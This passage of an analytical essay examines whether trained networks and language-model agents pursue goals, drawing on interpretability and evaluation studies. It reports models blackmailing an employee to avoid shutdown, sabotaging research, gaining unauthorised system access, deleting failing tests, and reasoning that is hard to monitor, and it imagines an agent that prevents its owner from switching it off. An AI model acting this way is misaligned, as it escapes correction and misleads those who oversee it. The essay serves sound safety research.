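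About halfway through the network, its activity is arranged in 128 grids, called channels, each roughly corresponding to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the location of the cheese, and replaced the activity in them with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the junction changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly by indicating where the cheese was.

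The researchers could redirect the network by raising just one of the 32,768 activation values at this stage. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They couldn't send it everywhere, and places far from its usual route to the top right were harder targets. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so there must have been other cheese-tracking circuits they hadn't found.

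They also recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference from its activity as it ran. This made it much less likely to go to the cheese. The subtraction often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese, so the resemblance to outcome devaluation may be superficial. A mouse will walk past cheese if it can't see it or no longer likes it, but only the second case is evidence about its goals. Adding the difference didn't make the network seek cheese more, although one might expect it to if the difference controlled how much the network valued cheese.

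The network therefore represented where the cheese was, and this representation, which the one-weight mouse lacked, helped to cause its behaviour. This still falls short of a goal in the narrow sense, because the experiments don't show that the network predicted the results of its moves or that the current value of cheese influenced those moves.

### Planning inside Sokoban networks

Researchers found better evidence of prediction in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a DRC network, which goes through several rounds of internal computation before each move. It had no built-in model of the game and learned from reward by a model-free method.

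The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activity at each square of the board the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions from the network's activity formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps before its first move, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

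A prediction of future moves might still have no influence on them. To test this, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short solution, which the network normally took, and a long one. They altered the network's activity to mark the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and to point its first step along the long route. The network then solved 90 to 99 per cent of puzzles about where the player should walk by the long route, and 56 to 81 per cent of those about where to push a box, depending on which layer was altered. Similar alterations in random directions worked at most about a third of the time on average. The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the ability to benefit from extra thinking time, which suggests that the network was using them.

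Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC network. They found channels that each represented movement in one direction, so strong activity at a square in a "right" channel meant a box there would move right. Erasing the stored activity in 59 such path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with only 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

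The weights between these channels extend a plan one square at a time. If a box is due to move right, they add activity to the square on its right, where the box would end up. The weights therefore contain part of a model of how actions change the board, although nobody built one in. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it, so that another route can take over. If two routes compete, the more active one suppresses the other. Although the network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, the researchers got it to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle by multiplying the weights that extend plans by 1.4.

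These results refute the idea that model-free training can produce only habits or stored values. A network can learn to construct a sequence of future moves and use it to guide its next move. Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a "mesa-optimizer", a term for a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. They found its main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

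The network also optimises something different from its reward. The game deducts 0.1 points for each step, so the reward favours short solutions, but the activity in the path channels doesn't include this penalty. The network usually picks the shorter route because a short route takes fewer rounds of computation to connect a box to a target, and so gets established first. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes. As Turner's argument would suggest, training by reward had produced a mechanism that usually earned a lot of reward without calculating it.

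This is the strongest evidence from these experiments for a teleological account. The network represents boxes reaching targets, and works backwards from the targets to choose its moves. But the interventions changed its plans without changing what the outcome was worth. In a devaluation test, experimenters might make targets of one colour worthless and tell the network so before it had any new experience of them. The network can find new ways to get boxes to targets, but that goal seems to be fixed. It would probably have no way to use the new information, because its tendency to pursue targets is built into its weights.

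### From small networks to large ones

The Sokoban networks had some advantages that a general-purpose agent lacks. Their internal grids match the board, so a plan can be represented as a path across the grid. Careless moves are also very harmful in Sokoban, whereas an agent can do well in CoinRun's training levels by running right and avoiding obstacles. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network of a different design that played Sokoban, and in a DRC network that played a small version of Pac-Man. The experiments show that training by reward can produce planning, but Bush and colleagues left open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

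Large language models also start reinforcement learning with knowledge that these networks never had. The CoinRun agent had to learn everything from the game's images and rewards, so it could not have had thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. The argument that Turner withdrew for language models therefore still applies to it. A language model may already have concepts of coins, rewards and the people who set the task, and training could strengthen its use of any of them.

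Varied training in CoinRun separated the coin from the end of the level, and the agent learned to follow the coin. But the coin and the reward always came together, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent would choose reward over the coin. The maze and Sokoban experiments couldn't show this either, because none of these networks could change its own score. An agent would have that choice if it could edit the program that grades its work.

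## Experiments on language-model agents

A language-model agent can often edit files, sometimes including the program that grades it. Unlike the CoinRun and Sokoban networks, it gets its goal from a user's written instruction, called a prompt. The model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further on examples and by reward. When used as an agent, it writes some reasoning and a command, another program runs the command and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats. The model needs no training on the particular goal in the prompt, so researchers can ask whether a goal it has only read about guides what it does.

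### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, in mazes drawn with text characters. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floor to dense walls with no loops. The model saw the whole maze and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. The researchers made ten mazes for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, ran the model ten times in each maze, and compared its moves with the best possible ones.

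In the smallest mazes 97 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's moves were optimal, and in the largest 79 per cent. Walls affected accuracy more than size did, lowering it from 100 per cent on open floor to 67 per cent in the densest mazes. Performance did not change significantly when the researchers mirrored, rotated or transposed the mazes, or swapped the start and the goal, so the model was evidently responding to where the goal was. The CoinRun agent, which had learned to run right, would have failed in a mirrored level.

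In another set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key it needed in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it, but it reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs.

The model had only a weak tendency to move towards the key. About 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, and only about two in a hundred were detours towards the key. Some of those would have happened by chance, because a random wrong move might bring the model closer to the key about half the time. A maze with two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, gave clearer evidence. An agent with no preference would take each route about half the time, but the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal slightly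 less often than in the same maze without a key (71 against 76 per cent), but with about 100 runs of each kind, this difference could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the instructions were competing with an association from the model's training, since keys usually mean progress in games. If so, the key triggered approach much as a familiar junction triggers a left turn in a mouse with a habit, and the model had a context-dependent motivation to approach keys. Unlike the key-collecting agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, GPT-OSS-20B had not been rewarded for collecting keys in these mazes. But the model might also have fetched the key in case it opened something, which would be goal-directed behaviour based on a mistaken belief. Telling the model that the key opened nothing would help to separate the two explanations, since a cautious planner should then ignore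 the key.

### A blurred map of the maze

A model may take a bad route because the goal has little influence on its choices or because it represents the maze poorly. To find out which, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. In 11-by-11 mazes, a simple linear probe identified 39 per cent of squares correctly, and a probe with an extra layer identified 76 per cent. The better probe usually found the model and the goal, but it also marked neighbouring squares, and it was poor at finding walls. Even in the largest mazes, its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were each off by less than two squares on average.

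The researchers then worked out which moves would have been best if the decoded map had been accurate. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. They infer that many of the model's failures come from a poor picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But with only four possible moves, a wrong move will often be right on a different map by chance. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (87 against 83 per cent, averaged over maze sizes). The decoded maps predicted the moves better once the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but extra positions give every move more chances to count as right.

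Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves together. It got the first five right in 7.3 per cent of runs when it used activity recorded before the model began to reason, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, however, because routes contain straight stretches, and a probe that detected only the general direction of the goal would do better. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy on the next move rose from 42 to 66 per cent, but its accuracy on sequences of five moves or more fell. The share of the map's squares that could be identified also fell, from 75 to 60 per cent. As it reasons, the model seems to replace a rough picture of the whole maze with a decision about the next step.

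Neither probe shows that the map or the plan causes the moves. In the Sokoban networks, researchers could change the route by altering the plan. Arghal and colleagues tried a similar change, inserting activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model processes the maze or just before it outputs its move. The first of these is close to giving the model a different maze. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had found the map had no effect. The evidence that a represented goal guides this model is therefore weaker than in Sokoban.

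### Separating effort from ability

An agent can also fail because it doesn't use the abilities it has. The maximum-entropy measure can't detect this, because a mouse that misses the cheese through clumsiness gets the same score as one that misses it through indifference. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

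GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R_c is the result the agent would get if it fully used its abilities. An agent scores 1 if it fully uses its abilities, even if it is clumsy, and 0 if it does no better than chance, even if it is skilful.

To estimate R_c, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of three, four or five blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement was off by about 10 per cent. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

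For example, suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 6 centimetres high. The three possible two-block towers are 17, 15 and 14 centimetres high, so choosing at random gives an average of 15.3. If the simulated agent averages 16.8 and the real model averages 16.2, the model's score is 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. This means the model achieved 60 per cent of the improvement over chance that its measuring ability allows.

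Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, all much weaker than the best current models. Some tasks required the models only to measure blocks. Others required them to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the test program changed a fifth of their actions at random and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, added "for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor tower. After checking, the researchers concluded that longer prompts could not account for the decline.

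The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, and in a similar order on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, so the scores seem to reflect a fairly general property. This property was distinct from skill, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified set of towers but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the design.

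A low score can have several explanations. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, and a model that follows this training will stop measuring early. Such a model might be balancing two goals, as a tired person does, or it might have a habit of measuring once and moving on. The score can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measures only how much of a model's ability goes into the stated goal. A score of 1 wouldn't prove that the model represented the goal either, since a well-trained habit could also make full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about counting measurements, noting that weaker models sometimes repeat the same command in a loop.

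### Do variable failures mean there is no goal?

Many failures of language models differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. They ran the same model on the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers spread around that average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

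The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. On all tasks, failures varied more when the models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions.

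Harder questions need more reasoning, which might explain the pattern. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each science question and each software repair into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally successful. This doesn't prove that long reasoning makes models erratic, because a model that is unsure on a particular attempt may both reason for longer and answer less predictably. When the researchers instructed models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to their number, as theory predicts, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

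Larger models were not consistently more or less coherent. In the Qwen3 family, bigger models made fewer errors on all kinds of questions. Variance accounted for a smaller share of their remaining error on easy questions and a larger share on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. This share, called error-incoherence, can rise even while both bias and variance fall. If squared bias drops from 8 to 1 and variance from 8 to 3, the total error falls from 16 to 4, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Something similar happened when the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the networks grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they improved more quickly at identifying the target than at reaching it reliably.

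Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of an unwanted goal. Critics object that an agent whose errors vary may still have goals, because it can pursue the same end in a different way each time. The measure of variability may then reflect only the differences in method.

Suppose an agent wants to sabotage a program without being noticed. On each run it breaks one feature at random, so that one of the program's ten tests fails. Each test then passes 90 per cent of the time. On SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues measure error as the average squared difference from a perfect set of passes, which here is 0.1. The squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9, even though the agent sabotaged the program every time. If the researchers had instead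 scored the whole program as 1 for working and 0 for broken, every run would have scored 0, and so error-incoherence would have been 0. Error-incoherence would also be 0 for an agent that has no goal but forgets the same final step every time, because it always fails the same test.

The objection is sound, so error-incoherence can't distinguish a teleological account from a non-teleological one. The study does provide evidence against the narrower claim that the models were consistently pursuing one particular wrong answer, which would have produced low error-incoherence. But to predict from this result how capable agents will fail in general, we would have to assume that an unwanted goal leads to the same measured outcome each time, and many goals, such as gaining money or avoiding detection, do not.

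Hägele and colleagues also limit their conclusion to training that rewards what the designers want, as they believe their tasks did. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect the consistent part of the error to dominate as models become more capable, because a capable model will reliably do what training rewarded.

### Reward hacking and motive

A system is "reward hacking" when it gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, its score is the share of tests that pass, and it deletes a test that keeps failing. The agent might want a high score, or it might want the tests to pass and have no interest in the score. It might also have taken its instructions literally and believe that the user wants a clean test report, or have a habit of removing whatever produces an error message because doing so was rewarded during training. Each of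 these would lead it to delete the test, so the deletion doesn't show that the agent pursues reward. Turner also distinguishes reward hacking from pursuing reward, and the behavioral selection model explains why training that rewards the deletion could favour any of these motives.

An agent that left the program broken and changed only the stored record of its score would provide better evidence of reward-seeking, because it would not have completed the assigned task. Even then, the agent might have come to regard a high number in that file as its task.

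It can also be unclear whether an agent's serious misbehaviour comes from a desire for reward. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in another company's test environment had connected them to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute then reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". On this diagnosis, the models pursued the exercise too single-mindedly, which they could do without wanting reward. But a model that wanted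 a high score might have done the same things, and Anthropic gave this diagnosis before finishing its analysis.

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts may not reveal its motive, even when it seems to. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a test in which a model reads emails in a fictional company and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Claude models that chose to blackmail Kyle often wrote that they had to prevent the shutdown because it would end their ability to serve the goal in their instructions. This looks like a clear case of choosing a means to a represented end.

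Kutasov and colleagues think the behavior came largely from a gap in Claude's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and included little that resembled an agent using tools. They believe that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in such stories tend to. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage cancer research when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Changing the name doesn't change the goal or the value of achieving it, so the goal can't fully explain the sabotage.

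Motivated reasoning is a further problem, because a model inclined to do something may write an argument to justify it. Some of its thinking may also never appear in writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So if a model deletes a test and never mentions its score, that is weak evidence that it doesn't care about the score. To test whether the written reasoning affects the action, researchers could edit the reasoning partway through and check whether the action changes, though the model might still have motives that it hasn't written down.

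### How far training carries over

A model that refuses to blackmail people because of a general aim or principle should also refuse in situations that look quite different, whereas a model that has learned a response to one kind of scene should refuse only in that kind of scene. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and compared how often it then misbehaved in three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

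| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning written out | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of examples always showed the right action but removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. Examples that also explained the action worked far better. The advice consisted only of conversations in which the user faced the dilemma, whereas the tests required the model to act for itself, using tools. It still worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations like the tests.

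The model trained on advice also did best in a separate audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on situations like the tests helped less outside those tests. Anthropic had used such training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Training on stories and documents also changed behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on text about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on fiction about AI systems that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

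If a model has only learned responses to particular scenes, it is hard to explain why giving advice should change what it does with tools. But the model might have learned to act as a thoughtful, principled character whenever an ethical problem comes up, rather than acquiring a new goal. That motivation would still depend on context, though it would apply in many contexts. It is also unclear whether the explanations themselves caused the change. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent. The rewriting may have improved the advice in several ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain why some of their methods work. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it.

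Lindsey is less optimistic about such training in general, writing seven months later that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, because Lindsey describes what often happens, while Kutasov and colleagues searched for the methods that generalized best and found others that generalized badly. Kutasov and colleagues also found signs of narrowness in their own successes. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what it thought and when asked what Claude thought, so it had not fully adopted the character that the training described.

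If a model's behaviour comes from many context-dependent motivations, training should have narrow effects, because it would change only the motivations it triggered. But the effects would also be narrow if the model had one stable goal that training left unchanged, and had only learned exceptions for the situations it was trained on. As with the mouse in the maze, researchers can't tell these accounts apart by observing where the behaviour appears unless they also change the value of the outcome.

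### Devaluing an outcome for a language model

Everitt and colleagues list devaluation among the tests that psychologists use on people, but they did not run it on their models. Their nearest equivalent was to tell Gemini 2.0 Flash, before it built a tower, "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". Its performance fell, especially with five blocks, and rose when they told it to "really go for it", though not to the level its abilities allowed. This isn't a proper devaluation test, because the discouraging message made no particular outcome worthless and came close to telling the model to make less effort. A model could respond to it without representing what its actions would achieve. The useless key also resembles a devaluation test, because keys are valuable in most games but worthless in this one. But Arghal and colleagues didn't first train the model to collect keys and then remove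 their value. The experiments by Hägele and Kutasov and their colleagues don't include a devaluation test either.

A closer equivalent of the rat experiments would need two actions with different outcomes. Suppose researchers use reward to train an agent to write reports for a city council, using weather records from tool K and traffic records from tool M. The prompt never explains which tool supplies which records, so the agent has to learn this during training. The researchers then stop the training and add a sentence to the prompt saying that this month's traffic records are corrupt and nobody will use them. During the test, the tools return only a receipt, so the agent gets no new evidence about the records.

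Suppose the agent called each tool in 98 out of 100 runs before the news. If it now calls K in 97 runs and M in 12, the value of the traffic records was guiding its use of M. If it calls K in 97 and M in 90, its use of M is mostly habit. If it calls K in 50 and M in 48, the news has only made it less active, as the discouraging prompt might. The tools have plain names because a model could avoid a tool called "traffic" just by matching words. The researchers should also ask the model, in a separate conversation with the same news, which records are worth having. If its answer still includes the traffic records, the devaluation has failed, as it did for some people in the food experiments.

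An ordinary language model that has just read about both tools in its prompt might pass the test easily, because it has had no chance to form a habit with them. Researchers should therefore vary the amount of training, as Adams did in his experiments on rats. They could also teach the agent the news through further training on documents, the method that Kutasov and colleagues used to teach Claude its constitution. The news would then no longer be in the agent's prompt when it acted, which would be more like making a mouse ill in its home cage. But further training changes the weights and might disturb the use of both tools, so the comparison with K would be essential.

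The same method could help the researchers find out what causes reward hacking, because they could make the records worthless to the user while still counting toward the score, or the reverse.

| News before the test | Agent that wants a useful report | Agent that wants a high score | Agent with a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will use the traffic records, but they still count towards the score | stops calling M | keeps calling M | keeps calling M |
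| The council needs the traffic records, but they no longer count towards the score | keeps calling M | stops calling M | keeps calling M |
| Nobody will use the traffic records, and they don't count towards the score | stops calling M | stops calling M | keeps calling M |

These predictions assume that the agent believes the news. A model that suspects it is being tested might call M, or refrain, because of what it expects the researchers to conclude. Its behavior might also depend on the setting, given how differently Claude Sonnet 4 behaved under another name. An agent that stops calling M in an office exercise might still call it in a game, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with different names and tasks.

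## What each account implies for designing general-purpose agents

An agent that pursued an end goal and treated its users as obstacles to it could do much more harm than one that wasted its users' time by repeatedly calling a useless tool out of habit. Designers of general-purpose agents therefore have reason to ask whether an agent needs an end goal, and what else could select its actions.

### Does a capable agent need a fixed goal?

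In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that succeeding at long tasks is nearly the same thing as behaving as if one wants something. A large engineering project runs into problems that nobody foresaw. A system that switched to a new target at every obstacle would hardly ever finish, so one that finishes reliably must keep finding ways round the obstacles and returning to the same target. Soares would say that it "wants" the target, using the word only to describe its behaviour. A kitchen blender doesn't want to blend apples, but we might start to say it did if it spat out oranges, fetched apples from the pantry and plugged itself back in, whatever was going on inside it. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and a chess program that wins however its opponent plays already has some.

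Soares adds that the target needn't be the one the designers intended, just as people invented contraception although evolution had selected them for leaving offspring. Goal misgeneralisation in trained networks is similar. If a system is very good at overcoming obstacles and its target isn't what people want, their attempt to shut it down is another obstacle for it to overcome.

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questioned a stronger assumption, that an advanced AI would have a fixed goal governing all its other thinking. In such a "wrapper-mind", learning, planning and reflection all serve the goal and can never revise it. People are the best example we have of general intelligence, and they don't seem to be built this way. They can use their intelligence to examine their goals as well as to reach them. For example, a woman may train as a lawyer to please her parents, come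 to doubt that this is a good reason, and become a gardener.

The two positions are compatible. Soares's argument requires an agent to keep its target despite the obstacles in a task, while nostalgebraist doubts that an agent must keep its target through everything, including its own reflection. Even the reluctant lawyer needs the persistence Soares describes, because she has to keep returning to a case for months to win it.

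AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, working toward goals that a user types into a prompt. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, describes the "harness" that engineers build around a model, a program that supplies the objective, checks the results, triggers retries and determines when to stop. An agent in a harness may work on one objective for days and then stop, and the same model can start on a different one the next minute. This is good evidence that long tasks don't require a permanent goal. It also fits Soares's narrower claim, since an agent that gave up on its objective at the first failed test would not finish.

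Some of the persistence comes from the harness, however. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of repairing a fault on each independent attempt. If the harness allows up to twenty attempts and stops at the first success, the chance of a repair is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 99.9 per cent, even if the model remembers nothing of its earlier attempts. Soares's description fits the model and harness together, but it leaves open whether the model alone pursues anything beyond the next attempt.

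Success at prompted tasks also doesn't rule out a permanent goal. A model might complete each task because it has a permanent goal of doing what users ask, or of getting reward, and the prompt would then only specify how to achieve it. Someone who assumes that these agents are wrapper-minds can make them fit the theory by choosing a general enough goal, much as a decision theorist can find a utility function for any policy. But the agents do undermine the argument that a wrapper-mind must exist because nothing else could finish long tasks.

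The more important disagreement is over what counts as an obstacle. An agent that works around missing files and broken software may not treat a person's instruction to stop in the same way. It could have learned one response to error messages and another to people, or its target could be to finish the program only as long as the user still wants it. But if an agent handles unfamiliar obstacles by working out what is keeping it from its target, it may sometimes conclude that a person is. Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which suggests that even a temporary goal taken from a prompt can be dangerous while the agent is pursuing it.

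### An objective and a planner

An agent that runs a bakery overnight might be able to order flour, rent ovens and change the staff rota. Its designers could make it choose its next action in at least four ways.

| Design | What selects the next action | Benefit | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective with a planner | the plan with the best predicted score | copes with situations nobody trained it for | pursues any mistake in the objective |
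| Drives with set points | the most pressing need | has a level at which it stops | tampers with the measurement, or stockpiles |
| Target instead of maximisation | any plan expected to hit the target | leaves room to prefer safer plans | may hit the target by extreme means |
| Approval of single actions | the rating a person would give the action | has no distant end to protect | inherits the person's errors |

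An agent that plans towards an explicit objective comes closest to the teleological account. Suppose a bakery owner tells the agent to maximise the number of loaves. It predicts the results of different plans and picks the one that should produce the most. If an oven breaks, it works out another way to bake. If the owner wants to sell rolls instead, she changes the objective and the agent's next plan changes too, just as a planning rat stops pressing a lever once the food it delivers has lost its value.

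More loaves are always better under this objective, so the agent has a use for every additional sack of flour. The owner also forgot to specify that customers have to buy the bread. A weak planner might do no harm despite this mistake, because it can only think of ordinary plans. A strong planner searches more widely, so it is more likely to find a plan that produces a huge number of loaves and ruins the bakery.

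### Drives with set points

Drives let an agent be satisfied with a limited amount of what it seeks. Psi-theory, which the psychologist Dietrich Dörner developed at the University of Bamberg, is a detailed design for a mind built on drives. The mind's bodily drives include getting food and avoiding damage, its social drive is for acceptance by others, and its cognitive drives are to reduce uncertainty and to become competent. Each drive has a set point, and the further the agent is from it, the stronger the urge. The agent learns which situations satisfy which urges, and these situations become its goals.

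Dörner's agent usually has several active urges and chooses between them by their strength and its chance of satisfying each one. Suppose we multiply the two to get a score. For a robot looking for fuel, a fuel urge of 0.8 and a 50 per cent chance of finding some give 0.40, while an urge to explore of 0.5 and a 90 per cent chance of learning something give 0.45. The robot would switch to exploring, but the theory adds a threshold that favours the current activity. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot keeps looking for fuel until another urge's score reaches 0.50. Without the threshold, small changes could make it switch back and forth and satisfy neither urge.

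In Psi-theory, an agent pursuing a goal first tries a learned routine, then plans if no routine works, and explores if it can't find a plan. The theory therefore combines the two accounts of behaviour. Its drives determine which outcomes matter, its routines resemble habits, and its planner selects actions to reach a represented end. Joscha Bach and others have built working versions, one of which has controlled robots. As a theory of people, it is hard to test because it has many adjustable parameters and makes mostly qualitative predictions. Its model of emotion has done better, since researchers have adjusted it to perform like people with different personalities.

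AI safety researchers who favour homeostatic agents, which keep several variables near set points, hope that an agent with enough flour will have no reason to buy more, and that an agent with several needs will have a reason not to sacrifice one to another. Suppose flour and staff rest are each 6 units below their set points, and the agent can make up 6 units in total tonight. If it measures its shortfall by adding the squares of the gaps, a simple version of Keramati and Gutkin's drive equation, using all 6 units on flour leaves a shortfall of 0² + 6² = 36. Dividing them equally leaves 3² + 3² = 18, so the agent divides them. Shkolnikov cites earlier work in which agents with a separate subagent for each need coped well when their surroundings changed and as the number of conflicting needs grew.

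A set point limits how much flour the agent wants in the store, but not what it will do to keep that amount there. If the agent only reacts to present shortages, it will order flour when stocks fall. If it plans to keep future shortages as small as possible, it may want to buy the mill to secure its supply. The agent may also manipulate the measurement instead of restocking the store. If its drive depends on the reading of a scale, it can satisfy the drive by putting a brick on the scale, as a rat can satisfy its appetite for sweetness with saccharin without being fed.

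One proposal for making general-purpose agents friendly is modelled on infants. An infant wants to be near its carer and also to explore, but can't fully do both. In time, a smile from across the room partly substitutes for being held, and later praise, good grades or a career may serve similar needs. An artificial agent that began with a need for human approval might likewise develop complex goals that still depended on pleasing people, while its other needs would stop any single goal from taking over. The evidence offered for this balance is that even severely addicted people still seek company. This is not very reassuring, since addiction can ruin a life without removing every other desire. By the proposal's own account, the process is also chaotic, so designers could not predict which substitutes an agent would learn. It might learn to flatter people, for example, if that produced smiles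 more reliably than honest work.

### Why a modest target can lead to immodest plans

The bakery's owner could instead ask for 100 loaves by six in the morning, with no credit for any more. An agent with this target may still have a reason to gather resources, depending on what it does about the chance of missing the target.

Suppose the bakery's only oven gets the loaves done with probability 0.99. The agent can rent backup ovens, each of which fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others. With one backup, the probability that both ovens fail is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

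| Backup ovens | Probability of 100 loaves | Gain from the last backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |

Even with a fixed number of loaves to bake, an agent that maximises the probability of hitting its target can always find another use for resources, because it is never quite certain of success. It will rent one backup oven, then a second, then every oven in town, since each adds a tenth as much to the probability as the one before and the objective has no penalty for renting more. It can then hire guards for the ovens and count the loaves again in case it miscounted. If the owner might switch it off before six, it can raise the probability further by making sure that she can't.

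Penalizing the agent for the resources it uses helps. If success is worth 1 and renting an oven carries a penalty of 0.001, renting one backup oven is worthwhile and renting a second is not. However, the designers then have to set a penalty for the loss of everything they care about, including the owner's ability to switch the agent off, and anything they leave out can be lost without penalty.

Designers could also tell the agent to accept any plan that succeeds with probability 0.99 or more. It would then not need a second oven. But a plan with fifty ovens also passes, so the number of ovens depends on how the agent chooses among the plans that pass.

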